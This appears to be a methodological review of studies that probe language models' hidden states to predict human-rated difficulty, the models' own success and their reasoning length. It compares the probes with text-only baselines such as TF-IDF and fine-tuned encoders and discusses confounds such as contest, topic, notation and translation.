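The egg question is worded like a GSM8K problem, but finding the answer, 43, takes more than the few steps of arithmetic those problems usually need. The group question uses the vocabulary of abstract algebra, but the answer is 1 by definition. A probe should score the egg question higher if it reads difficulty, and the group question higher if it reads style or topic.

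Lee and colleagues could also have tested whether the probe correctly ranks questions within GSM8K by difficulty. They treat GSM8K as having no difficulty labels, but the collection by Ding and colleagues had included difficulty scores for it since 2024. A good ranking within GSM8K would be much harder to explain by the overall contrast between stories and formulas.

### Length and word counts on the same AMC questions

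Lugoloobi and colleagues made the comparison that the earlier AMC study lacked. They trained each probe on 640 AMC problems, used another 160 to choose the layer, token position and penalty on large weights, and tested the chosen probe once on 2,975 more. They did this for two Qwen mathematics models and for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. The table gives Spearman correlations with human-rated difficulty.

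| Model | Length | TF-IDF | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The test set has almost 3,000 questions, so the correlations for the probes and TF-IDF each have a sampling error of 0.01 or less, which is too small to explain a gap of 0.09 to 0.15. The choice of layer can't explain the gap either, because it was made using separate questions. The small neural networks did no better than the linear probes, which suggests that a weighted sum of the activations already captures most of the information about difficulty available at these positions.

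As in the 60-model study, probe scores barely depend on how good the model is at mathematics. On problems from the AIME, one of the harder contests in the AMC subset, the 1.5B Qwen model gets 32% right by majority vote over five attempts, while GPT-OSS at high effort gets 96%. Their probes for human difficulty score 0.85 and 0.83. (Probes for the models' own success rates do less well, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64.)

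Length is a poor guide to the difficulty of contest problems because hard ones can be short. The cupcake problem mentioned earlier has 28 words, and the much harder 16 × 16 table problem has only a few more. Easy problems often need a few sentences to set up an everyday situation, while hard ones can use compact mathematical language. In the English passages of Kogan and colleagues, by contrast, longer sentences directly demand more of a learner.

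A problem's words are more useful than its length for predicting difficulty. "Cupcake" and "minutes" suggest a rate problem for younger students, while "distinct integers" suggests combinatorics or number theory. A classifier can learn that such words tend to accompany different difficulty scores without being able to solve the problem. The length result therefore rules out only one surface feature. If Lugoloobi and colleagues had reported no other baseline, comparing 0.85 for the probes with 0.15 for length would have made the probes look far more impressive than they are.

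### How much the probe adds to word counts

The two correlations with difficulty don't tell us directly how much of the probe's prediction is independent of TF-IDF. For that, we also need the correlation between the two sets of predictions, which Lugoloobi and colleagues don't report. Suppose it is 0.80. For a probe at 0.85 and TF-IDF at 0.72, the partial correlation between the probe's output and difficulty, controlling for the TF-IDF prediction, is

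r = (0.85 − 0.80 × 0.72) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.72²))

= 0.274 / √(0.36 × 0.4816)

≈ 0.66

The assumed value of 0.80 turns out to matter little. With 0.70 the result is 0.70, and with 0.90 it is 0.67. For any value, the partial correlation is at least

√((0.85² − 0.72²) / (1 − 0.72²)) ≈ 0.65

The same lower bound is about 0.56 for GPT-OSS at high effort and 0.70 for the 7B Qwen model. The probes must therefore use a good deal of information that the TF-IDF classifier's predictions lack.

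That information could be concrete, such as word order, the fact that "prime" and "divisor" belong to the same subject, or the structure of a formula. The calculation also controls only for what this classifier learned from 640 questions, which is less than could be learned from word counts. Arora and colleagues found that pretrained representations tend to have their largest advantage over simpler ones when training data are scarce.

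Two easy changes would make the baseline stronger. The first is to give it more data by training on the 2,975 test questions and testing on the smaller set. Ding and colleagues swapped the two sets in this way when they fine-tuned a model on the AMC problems. The second is to keep more of the text. Lugoloobi and colleagues reduced words to their base forms and removed stopwords, common words that text classifiers often discard. They used the library spaCy, whose standard stopword list includes "all", "each", "every" and "such". These words can matter in mathematics, because "find all integers such that" is a different task from "find an integer such that".

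### Contest, topic and notation

The AMC subset pools six contests: the AMC 8, AMC 10 and AMC 12, the AIME, and the November and February rounds of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Art of Problem Solving rates the AMC 10 at 1 to 2 on its ten-point scale and HMMT February at around 6. Even a classifier that recognised only the contest would therefore predict difficulty fairly well.

The way Ding and colleagues computed the labels from contestants' results makes the contest especially important. They assumed that students who enter a given level of contest are equally able from year to year. Leaving out guessing, the item response formula gives

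d = θ − ln(P / (1 − P))

where d is difficulty, θ is the contestants' ability and P is the share who solved the problem. If half the contestants solve it, the logarithm is zero and d equals θ. Suppose the contestants have an ability of 0 in one contest and 2 in another. Two problems that each defeat half the field then receive difficulties of 0 and 2, and the entire difference comes from the contest.

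This is a sensible way to put contests on one scale, because a problem that half of HMMT entrants miss is harder than one that half of a middle-school field misses. But it also makes the labels easier to predict from clues about the contest. If differences between contests accounted for half the variance in difficulty, the predictions of a classifier given only the contest would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with the labels, almost exactly what TF-IDF achieves. The true share could be higher or lower, and neither AMC study reports a baseline that uses the contest alone.

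Several features could reveal the contest:

- **Subject.** HMMT February has had tests devoted to calculus, which the AMC and AIME don't require. A derivative in the question is therefore strong evidence of a hard contest, even if that particular derivative is easy.
- **Phrasing.** AIME answers must be whole numbers from 0 to 999. When the natural answer is a fraction, the problem often calls it m/n and asks for m + n, with m and n "relatively prime".
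- **Typesetting.** Ding and colleagues took the AMC and AIME problems from web pages and used text-recognition software on PDF files for HMMT. They standardised the formulas afterwards, but some differences may remain.

A probe can use these clues better than TF-IDF can, because it can treat "derivative" and "tangent line" as related and recognise a system of equations whichever letters stand for the variables. Both abilities would raise the probe's score without requiring it to estimate how hard the particular problem is.

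These clues are much less useful within a single contest. The dataset records each problem's source, so a researcher could compute the correlations for the probe and TF-IDF separately for each contest and compare them. If the probe still did well on AMC 12 problems alone, for example, recognising the contest could not explain the result. Recognising the topic still could, because geometry and probability problems may differ in average difficulty within the same contest, so the researcher would also need to compare problems on the same topic.

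### Fine-tuned text encoders as a stronger baseline

Neither AMC study compares its probes with a fine-tuned text encoder, a small pretrained model with all its weights trained to predict difficulty. Such a baseline can use synonyms, word order and topic. *Reasoning and Sampling-Augmented MCQ Difficulty Prediction via LLMs* uses one for mathematics questions, alongside a linear regression on nine features of sentence structure.

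Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) make the closest direct comparison with a probe in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*. They predicted difficulty for GSM8K, for a set of logic puzzles from the BBH benchmark, and for WinoGrande, in which a reader must work out what fills a blank in a sentence. The difficulty labels come from the answers of thousands of language models, not from human ratings. The table shows R², the share of variation in difficulty that each method explains on held-out questions. A negative R² means the method did worse than guessing the average.

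| Method | GSM8K | Logic puzzles | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.36 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Linear probe on Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| Linear probe on a Qwen embedding model | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

RoBERTa beats the Gemma probe on both datasets where difficulty is predictable, although it is an older and far smaller model. On GSM8K, RoBERTa's R² of 0.36 implies a correlation of at least 0.60, about the same as the 0.58 that Lugoloobi and Russell obtained from their best model. The comparison is rough because the studies used different training sets and different kinds of correlation. Even so, a text encoder that can't do much arithmetic appears to predict GSM8K difficulty about as well as a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model.

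This doesn't prove that the Gemma probe reads only surface features. Fine-tuning adjusts every weight in RoBERTa, whereas the probe can only weight Gemma's existing activations. Cui and colleagues also used a single representation of the last token, while the AMC studies searched across layers and positions for the best one. RoBERTa may itself learn something more abstract than wording. Still, it would be useful to test whether the AMC probes could beat a fine-tuned encoder and not just TF-IDF.

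The logic puzzles show how pooling tasks can help any classifier. They come from six tasks, including versions of the same puzzle with three, five and seven objects to put in order. A classifier can easily recognise the version from the text, and the version is a good clue to difficulty. Here the surface cue is also a cause of difficulty, because ordering seven objects takes more work than ordering three.

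To measure difficulty in a more interpretable way, Cui and colleagues also had a language model compare hard and easy questions, propose explanations for the difference, and judge which explanations applied to each question. One explanation for GSM8K was that intermediate results feed into later calculations. Adding these judgements raised the Gemma probe's R² on GSM8K by about 0.19, roughly doubling it, and raised RoBERTa's from 0.36 to 0.47. The Gemma probe had therefore missed a good deal of information about what a solution involves, although a probe of a different layer might have captured more of it.

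Another explanation they gave was that some reference answers were wrong. This affected only about 1% of GSM8K questions, but those questions were about two standard deviations harder than the rest because models that solved them correctly were marked wrong. A probe that sees only the question is unlikely to predict these errors, so they put the maximum score slightly below 1. They are too rare to explain most of the gap between GSM8K and AMC.

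Both the encoder and the probes failed on WinoGrande. The dataset's creators had tried to minimise statistical cues in the wording, so the methods may have failed because they depend on such cues. However, people also find it hard to say which WinoGrande questions are harder, and they agree with the model-derived ranking on 73% of pairs. Cui and colleagues estimate from this agreement rate that even a good predictor could explain only about 45% of the variation. The probes explained none of it, so noisy labels do not fully explain their failure.

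## Probes that predict a model's own success or reasoning length

A human difficulty rating is the same for every model, but a label based on a model's behaviour can differ between models. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave three models of similar size 10,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. For each pair of models, there were between 2,500 and 3,000 problems that only one of them solved. A probe that reads only a problem's general difficulty can't predict which of the two models will solve it.

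A probe that predicts a model's own success or reasoning length may still rely only on surface wording. A text-only classifier trained on one model's results can learn that the model tends to fail on geometry or on long questions. But labels taken from a model's own results allow a new test of whether its hidden states predict its success better than another model's states do.

### Success rates on contest problems

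Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict success rates on the same AMC problems they had used for human-rated difficulty. The table gives Spearman correlations on the 2,975 test problems.

| Model | Length | TF-IDF | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
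| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

All the linear probes score lower than they did on human ratings, where they scored 0.83 to 0.87, but they still beat TF-IDF by 0.15 to 0.19. The partial correlation between the probe's output and the success rate, controlling for the TF-IDF prediction, is at least 0.49 for the Qwen models and at least 0.32 for GPT-OSS at high effort, by the same lower bound as before. Length predicts these models' success better than it predicts human difficulty, where its correlation was 0.15.

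The linear probe's score falls from 0.58 to 0.40 as GPT-OSS reasons more. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as a sign that information about the model's own success becomes harder to read from its hidden states. But the TF-IDF score, which doesn't depend on hidden states, falls proportionally more, from 0.42 to 0.25, so much of the decline probably comes from the labels.

One reason is that GPT-OSS solves more of the problems at high effort, which leaves less variation to predict. Suppose it either always or never solves each problem, and let p be the share it solves. A probe that gives every problem a different score, and ranks all the solved ones above all the unsolved ones, then has a Spearman correlation of

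√(3p(1 − p))

GPT-OSS solves 60% of the AMC problems at low effort and 84% at high effort, by majority vote over five answers. The formula gives a maximum score of 0.85 at low effort and 0.64 at high effort, so even a perfect ranking would score about a quarter lower at high effort. These limits are approximate because the real labels have six possible values.

AUROC doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the share of problems solved. When the label is whether the majority vote is right, the linear probe's AUROC on AMC still falls from 0.79 to 0.69, and TF-IDF's falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The problems that GPT-OSS gets wrong at high effort are harder to pick out with either method.

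The probe's predictions of success only partly match human difficulty ratings, with a correlation of about 0.65 at low reasoning effort and about 0.45 at high effort. They are also better than the human ratings at predicting which problems GPT-OSS will get right. This is good evidence that the probe has learned something about this model, though a text-only classifier trained on the model's results could learn some of the same things.

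### Right-or-wrong labels

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the majority-vote answer or the greedy-decoding answer is correct. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the likeliest next token. They average the AUROC over MATH, GSM8K and the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Linear probes usually score higher than question length, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B with greedy decoding, question length scores 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68.

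That average is hard to interpret because the model solved none of the AIME problems with greedy decoding. AUROC compares successes with failures, so it is undefined on a dataset with no successes.

The small AIME set distorts other averages as well, because its 30 problems count as much as the 5,000 test problems from MATH. For GPT-OSS, the linear probe's average falls from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, which Lugoloobi and colleagues again attribute to longer reasoning. At high effort, however, GPT-OSS failed only two AIME problems. The probe's AIME score of 0.375 therefore depends on where it ranked those two problems. The larger datasets give a steadier picture of how well each method predicts the majority vote:

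| Model | TF-IDF, MATH | Linear probe, MATH | TF-IDF, GSM8K | Linear probe, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.771 | 0.838 | 0.582 | 0.717 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.761 | 0.845 | 0.568 | 0.784 |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 0.771 | 0.848 | 0.670 | 0.767 |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 0.781 | 0.842 | 0.580 | 0.660 |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 0.783 | 0.855 | 0.627 | 0.680 |

The probe does as well at high effort as at low effort on MATH, but worse on GSM8K. The higher average score of neural network probes at high effort (0.76, against 0.64 for linear probes) also comes from AIME, since the neural network scores lower than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

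The linear probe beats TF-IDF in every row of the table. On MATH it leads by only 0.06 to 0.08, and TF-IDF, which uses only word counts, achieves most of the probe's improvement over chance. TF-IDF does much worse on GSM8K, where the questions are more alike, and for the two Qwen models it does slightly worse than length.

Wording alone also predicts success fairly well in programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems, the label is whether at least one of five attempts succeeds. TF-IDF scores 0.86 and 0.84 for two Qwen coding models, while the linear probes score 0.91 and 0.90. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, TF-IDF scores 0.83 and the linear probe 0.81. With 341 test problems, a difference of 0.02 is too small to show which is better, so this result gives no evidence that the probe reads anything beyond the wording.

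### A correctness direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, asked whether a probe trained on one kind of question could predict success on others. They used six models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and a very simple probe. For each model, they averaged the hidden states at the end of the questions it answered correctly (μ_true) and of those it got wrong (μ_false), then took the difference:

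w = μ_true − μ_false

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A question scores high if its hidden state lies towards the correct side. They trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on five other datasets without retraining. Three ask for one kind of fact each (the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities and the winners of Olympic medals). The other two are simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") and GSM8K.

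For comparison, they trained logistic regression on text embeddings from a separate OpenAI model, again using only TriviaQA. The table shows the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Text embeddings | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76–0.85 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Cities | 0.66–0.71 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.34–0.53 | 0.78–0.86 |
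| Olympic medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text embeddings do better for five of the six models. With boosted decision trees, a more flexible classifier, they do better for all six. The advantage of the hidden states appears only on new datasets. There, leaving out GSM8K, the correctness direction beats the embeddings in 23 of 24 comparisons. (The exception is Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals.)

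Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own abilities that the embeddings lack. But the classifiers also differ. The difference of averages used on the hidden states has little capacity to fit quirks of TriviaQA, while the logistic regression used on the embeddings can adjust 3,072 weights to them. The decision trees suggest that this matters, because with the same embeddings they beat logistic regression on TriviaQA for every model but did worse on notable people and cities for every model. A difference of averages on the embeddings would have been a fairer comparison.

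The direction may well reflect how familiar the subject of a question is. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" tended to score lowest. Familiarity is more abstract than wording, since the spelling of "Einstein" doesn't indicate fame, and it would help predict correct answers on most factual datasets. But Einstein is familiar to every language model, so a probe could detect fame without detecting anything specific to the model it was trained on.

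On simple arithmetic, the probe may be detecting only how long the numbers are. Sums with large numbers are harder, so a count of digits might predict the models' errors about as well as the probe does. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues don't report that baseline.

The direction trained on TriviaQA predicts correctness on GSM8K little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding more TriviaQA training data didn't help. The researchers suggest that models may represent factual and mathematical correctness differently. Probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself mostly scored between 0.66 and 0.78, so the failure is in transfer from TriviaQA to GSM8K.

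The label may also mean something different in the two studies. The models tested by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues solved 11% to 44% of GSM8K, whereas the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 69% in the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues. The prompts in the first study probably left less room for step-by-step working. Predicting whether a model can solve a word problem without writing out the steps is a different task from predicting whether it will make a mistake while writing them out.

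### Easy and hard questions from three attempts

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, report some of the highest scores for predicting a model's success. They call a question easy if the model answers it correctly in three independent attempts, and hard otherwise. Their probe is a small neural network that estimates the value V of a hidden state, meaning how good the finished answer is likely to be. They train it on the states at every token of the model's answers, using the rule

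V(s_t) = γ · E[V(s_(t+1))]

where s_t is the state after t tokens, E is the average over possible continuations, and γ is a discount factor. At the last token, the value should match the answer's actual quality. To judge a new question, the probe needs only the state before the first token of the answer.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both text and images, the AUROC was 0.94 on MMBench, 0.93 on ScienceQA and 0.86 on MathVista. All three benchmarks use questions with pictures. For a second model, the AUROC was 0.91 on MMBench and 0.92 on ScienceQA.

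These scores are hard to compare with the others in this section because Zhu and colleagues' baselines don't include a simple classifier trained on the question's words. Their baselines are methods such as asking the model how hard the question is, or checking whether its answers agree with each other. On MMBench with the Qwen model, the best of the five baselines scored 0.81 and three scored below chance. MMBench and ScienceQA mix many kinds of question, so a classifier could do well on them by recognising the kind of question.

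The discount factor γ might add another confound. If γ is below 1, the value shrinks with every token the model still has to write, so the probe would partly be predicting the length of the answer. With γ = 0.99, for example, a question answered correctly in 100 tokens has a value of 0.37.

### Reasoning length

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they usually write more on harder problems. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes to predict the length of this reasoning from the hidden state at the marker that opens it. They used models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and trained the probes on 90% of the MATH problems. On the other 10%, predicted and actual token counts correlated at above 0.8 across a range of models. The probes did better in deeper layers.

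Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan the length of their reasoning in advance, but length can be predictable without a plan. Anyone can tell that adding the whole numbers from 1 to 50 one at a time will take more writing than adding 2 and 3. The MATH problems also span five difficulty levels, and a random split puts similar problems in the training and test sets. The main analysis doesn't compare the probes with a text-only classifier, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.8 comes from recognising the topic or level.

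Sheng and colleagues also found that the probe predicts longer reasoning for questions altered by an attack that makes models overthink. Since the attack changes the prompt, a text-only classifier might also detect the attack.

Ishraq and colleagues report text-only baselines. They measured the reasoning length of Qwen3.5-4B on 497 problems from OlympiadBench, AMC and AIME, then trained probes on four models to predict that length and scored the probes with cross-validation.

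| Predictor | Spearman correlation with reasoning length |
|---|---|
| Twelve surface features | 0.52 |
| TF-IDF | 0.60 |
| Probe on one layer in the first tenth of the model | 0.69 |
| Probes on all layers, averaged | 0.77–0.79 |

The surface features explain about half of the variance in the probe's predictions. The other half may reflect difficulty, but it may also include topic, notation and any wording that the twelve features miss. The gap of 0.17 or more between the probe and TF-IDF is more informative. It is too large to be chance with 497 problems, so some information is easier to extract from the hidden states than from word counts.

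Ishraq and colleagues list "irreducible fraction", "1000" and "least" as clues to long predicted reasoning, and "compute" and "what is" as clues to short. AIME problems often ask for the remainder when a large number is divided by 1000, so "1000" may simply identify the contest. Scores within each contest would help to settle whether it does, as with the AMC probes for human difficulty.

The label also has a maximum, because Qwen's outputs were limited to 32,768 tokens. On 28% of the problems, Qwen reached that limit in both runs, so those problems all have the same label even though some would have taken much longer than others.

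Reasoning length may track how hard a problem is for people more closely than how likely the model is to solve it. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS writes more on AMC problems that people find hard, even when it solves them reliably. A probe that predicts reasoning length well may therefore not predict success well.

### Prompt-stage probes of reasoning models

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, tested whether training a model to reason also teaches it to judge difficulty in advance. If so, difficulty should be easier to predict from a reasoning model's hidden states before it starts writing than from those of an ordinary chat model. They compared six pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and a chat model from the same family, on 500 programming problems, 500 MATH problems and 500 logic puzzles. They ran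 32 models on every problem and fitted an item response model to the results to put difficulty on one scale. They then trained ridge regression to predict the difficulty scores from the hidden state at the final prompt token.

On the programming problems, the difference in R² between the reasoning model and the other model in each pair was close to zero, and its sign varied from pair to pair, even though the reasoning models were far better at solving these problems. Difficulty seems to be about as easy to read from a model that can't solve hard problems as from one that can, which fits the finding that model size had almost no effect on the AMC probes.

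The label here is difficulty for 32 models combined, so results based on it can't show whether a model's states predict that model's own failures. On the logic puzzles, difficulty also has a correlation of 0.56 with a surface feature, the number of clauses, which ranges from 4 to 45.

Probing before the first token avoids a serious confound, the length of the answer. Gjølbye and colleagues also studied hidden states while the models wrote, treating the sequence of states as a path and measuring how direct it was (the distance from start to end divided by the length of the path). On programming problems, the typical reasoning model's path was less direct for harder problems, with a correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness. But harder problems lead to longer answers, and longer paths are almost always less direct. After adjustment for the number of tokens, the correlation changed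 to +0.41.

### A model's own states against another model's

Ashuach and colleagues made the most direct test of whether a model's hidden states contain information about its own success that other models' states lack. For example, they trained separate probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B as each read the same questions, all to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. They also tried a text-embedding model of similar size, and repeated the procedure with Gemma and Qwen as the targets.

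If a model's states contain private information about its success, a probe trained on them should predict that success better than probes trained on other models' states or on text embeddings. On the full test sets, it generally didn't. In mathematics, other models' states and text embeddings worked as well as the model's own states. On factual questions, only Gemma's own probe had a clear lead. Gemma's states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success, so its lead may simply reflect better representations of the questions.

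Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real difference. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so if Gemma's states show that Gemma knows an answer, they also help predict Llama's success. The researchers therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table shows the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers. These figures come from a version of the experiment with a fourth, larger model.

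| Target model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

On factual questions where models disagree, a probe predicts a model's success slightly better from that model's own states than from another model's. One model having better representations overall can't explain this advantage, because it holds whichever model's success is being predicted. The advantage is absent in early layers and grows with depth, which would make sense if it came from the model retrieving a fact or failing to.

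In mathematics, the target model's own states still have no advantage over other models' states at any depth. On GSM1K, a set of word problems modelled on GSM8K, the other models' states even did better when the target was one of the three smaller models, though any two of those three differ on only 142 to 216 questions.

The factual advantage is probably smaller than it looks. On the disagreement questions, Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right. Any sign in Gemma's states that Gemma knows the answer helped to predict Llama's success on the full set, but on these questions it is a sign that Llama is wrong. The gap therefore combines the information that Llama's states add with a penalty on predictions from Gemma's states. It is still evidence of model-specific information, because this reversal could not happen without such information, but it overstates how useful that information is.

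The probes also score poorly on these questions in absolute terms. Ashuach and colleagues express each gap as a share of the distance between the outside probe's score and 1. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gap of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, so the outside probe scores about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. Gemma's own probe reaches only about 0.56 even at the best layer. On the full test sets, therefore, success probes must mostly read information that other models share.

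To find out what that shared information is, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses" followed by a list. They ran the model on this text and trained a probe to predict success on the original question. The probe kept 54% to 75% of the original probe's advantage over chance on the three factual datasets and 76% on MATH, so a question's topic is apparently enough for most of the advantage. On the word problems in GSM1K, the probe fell to chance. The original probe must therefore use something that the list leaves out, which could be the structure of the calculation but could also be the question's length or how many numbers it contains.

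Probes on Gemma's states can also predict Llama's success in mathematics. This counts against the claim that such probes pick up a model's private estimate of its own chances, but it doesn't show that they read only surface wording. Gemma may represent a problem's difficulty just as Llama does, and the states of either model would then predict Llama's success.

Ishraq and colleagues trained probes on four models to predict the same thing, Qwen's reasoning length. On 51 problems outside the training data, the correlations between the probes' predictions were at least 0.926. We would expect this agreement if the probes succeeded, so it can't show whether each model also contains information about its own reasoning length.

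The probes agree more than their accuracy alone would explain. Each probe correlates with the label at about 0.78, so if their errors were independent, two probes would correlate with each other at only about 0.61 (0.78 × 0.78). They must share many errors, probably because they respond to the same features of the problems and were trained on the same 497 examples.

A probe on Qwen's own states predicts Qwen's reasoning length with a correlation of 0.786, compared with 0.788 for a probe on the states of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model from a different developer. For this one target, a model's own states have no advantage. A full test would measure the reasoning length of all four models, train probes to predict each model's length from every model's states, and examine the problems on which one model writes much more than another.

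## Transfer to new languages and new tasks

A probe that relies on particular words should fail on questions that don't contain them. For example, a probe that responds only to the English word "derivative" should fail on questions written in Korean. To check whether a probe relies on wording, researchers train it on one set of questions and test it, without retraining, on questions in another language, task or subject.

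When a probe transfers to new questions, cues that those questions lack can't explain its success, but cues that they share with the training questions still could. Failure is harder to interpret because a probe can fail even when the hidden states contain a usable difficulty feature, as in the example from Kumar and colleagues.

### Contest problems in 21 languages

In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to translate the 3,975 AMC problems from English into 20 other languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Swahili. They used about 3,000 problems for training and 1,000 for testing, with the same split in every language. A probe trained in English and tested in Swahili therefore can't succeed by recognising translations of its training problems.

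The probes are ridge regressions that predict human-rated difficulty from the hidden state of the final prompt token. There is a separate probe for each layer and language, and each was tested in all 21 languages. The table gives average Spearman correlations between predicted and human-rated difficulty, using the best layer for each pair of training and test languages.

| Model | Same language | New language | Best layer, same language | Best layer, new language |
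|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 0.822 | 0.783 | 30.1 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | 0.805 | 0.771 | 22.6 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | 0.797 | 0.761 | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 0.849 | 0.783 | 14.3 | 8.6 |

Changing the language lowers Llama-3.1-8B's score by only about 0.04. Its score of 0.783 is higher than the 0.72 to 0.74 that Lugoloobi and colleagues obtained with a TF-IDF classifier trained and tested in English, although that classifier had only 640 training problems. A word-count classifier trained in English would recognise hardly any Korean words, so the probes must be using something other than the vocabulary of one language.

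The choice of layer matters much more for transfer than within a language. At the layer that works best within a language, around layer 30 in Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation in a new language is about 0.61, on average 0.177 below its peak. Using the layer that works best for transfer lowers the correlation within a language by only 0.014. Civelli and colleagues conclude that models first form a language-independent representation of difficulty, which later layers make language-specific.

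The drop of 0.177 is good evidence that the directions predicting difficulty differ more between languages in the late layers. A constant offset between, say, English and Korean hidden states can't explain the drop, because it would shift every Korean prediction by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

The evidence that later layers improve the estimate within a language is weaker. Civelli and colleagues chose the layer and the ridge penalty using the test problems, which slightly inflates the best scores. With 1,000 test problems, a correlation of 0.8 has a sampling error of about 0.01, so the gain of 0.014 at layer 30 may be partly luck. The best layer within a language also isn't always late, since in Qwen it is around layer 14 of 36.

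### What translation leaves unchanged

When "What is the last digit of 3^2026?" is translated into French as "Quel est le dernier chiffre de 3^2026 ?", the words change but the formula stays the same. A probe that associates certain symbols, numbers or LaTeX commands with hard problems could therefore transfer to every language without detecting difficulty itself. Problems that are long in English also tend to be long in other languages, such as Thai, but this matters less here because length barely predicts difficulty on the AMC problems.

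Topic is a more serious concern because translation preserves it. A calculus problem is still about calculus in Greek. Translation also preserves signs of the contest a problem came from, such as the request for m + n in some AIME problems. The difficulty labels depend heavily on the contest, so these clues could help a probe predict them. A multilingual model probably represents "derivative" and the French "dérivée" similarly, so a probe that had learned each topic's typical difficulty in English could apply it in French.

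The pattern across layers doesn't settle whether the probes read difficulty or meaning. Civelli and colleagues point out that it matches earlier findings about meaning in general, which suggest that models work in a shared conceptual space before producing text in a particular language. If so, a probe for topic should also transfer best from the earlier layers. The abstract of the conference version of their paper describes difficulty as a signal "not tied to surface meaning", but a good translation preserves meaning, so translation alone can't separate it from difficulty.

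Civelli and colleagues' check on the translations has a similar problem. An automatic measure of translation quality gave scores from 0.61 for Swahili to 0.83 for Italian, and they argue that the probes' successful transfer is further evidence that the translations are adequate. But a probe that relied on formulas would transfer even to a garbled translation, as long as the formulas were intact.

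Several further controls would help:

- **Notation.** A researcher could delete all ordinary words from the problems and train a text-only classifier on the remaining formulas and numbers. These are nearly the same in every language, so an experiment in English would show how much notation alone can explain.
- **Contest.** Besides computing correlations within each contest, a researcher could train a probe to identify the contest and test it in the same 21 languages, to see whether such information transfers equally well.
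- **Topic.** The probe could train on algebra and geometry in one language and be tested on number theory in another.

### Planning tasks absent from training

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* tests transfer to new tasks within English. Its 1,040 questions come from ACPBench-Hard, a planning test with eight tasks of 130 questions each. Each question describes a situation, such as packages to be delivered by truck and plane, and the actions available. One task is to list all the actions that are possible now. Another is to name an action that can never become possible.

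The researchers estimated difficulty from the answers of models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. They used an item response model with two kinds of ability and difficulty:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − d₁) · σ(θ₂ − d₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

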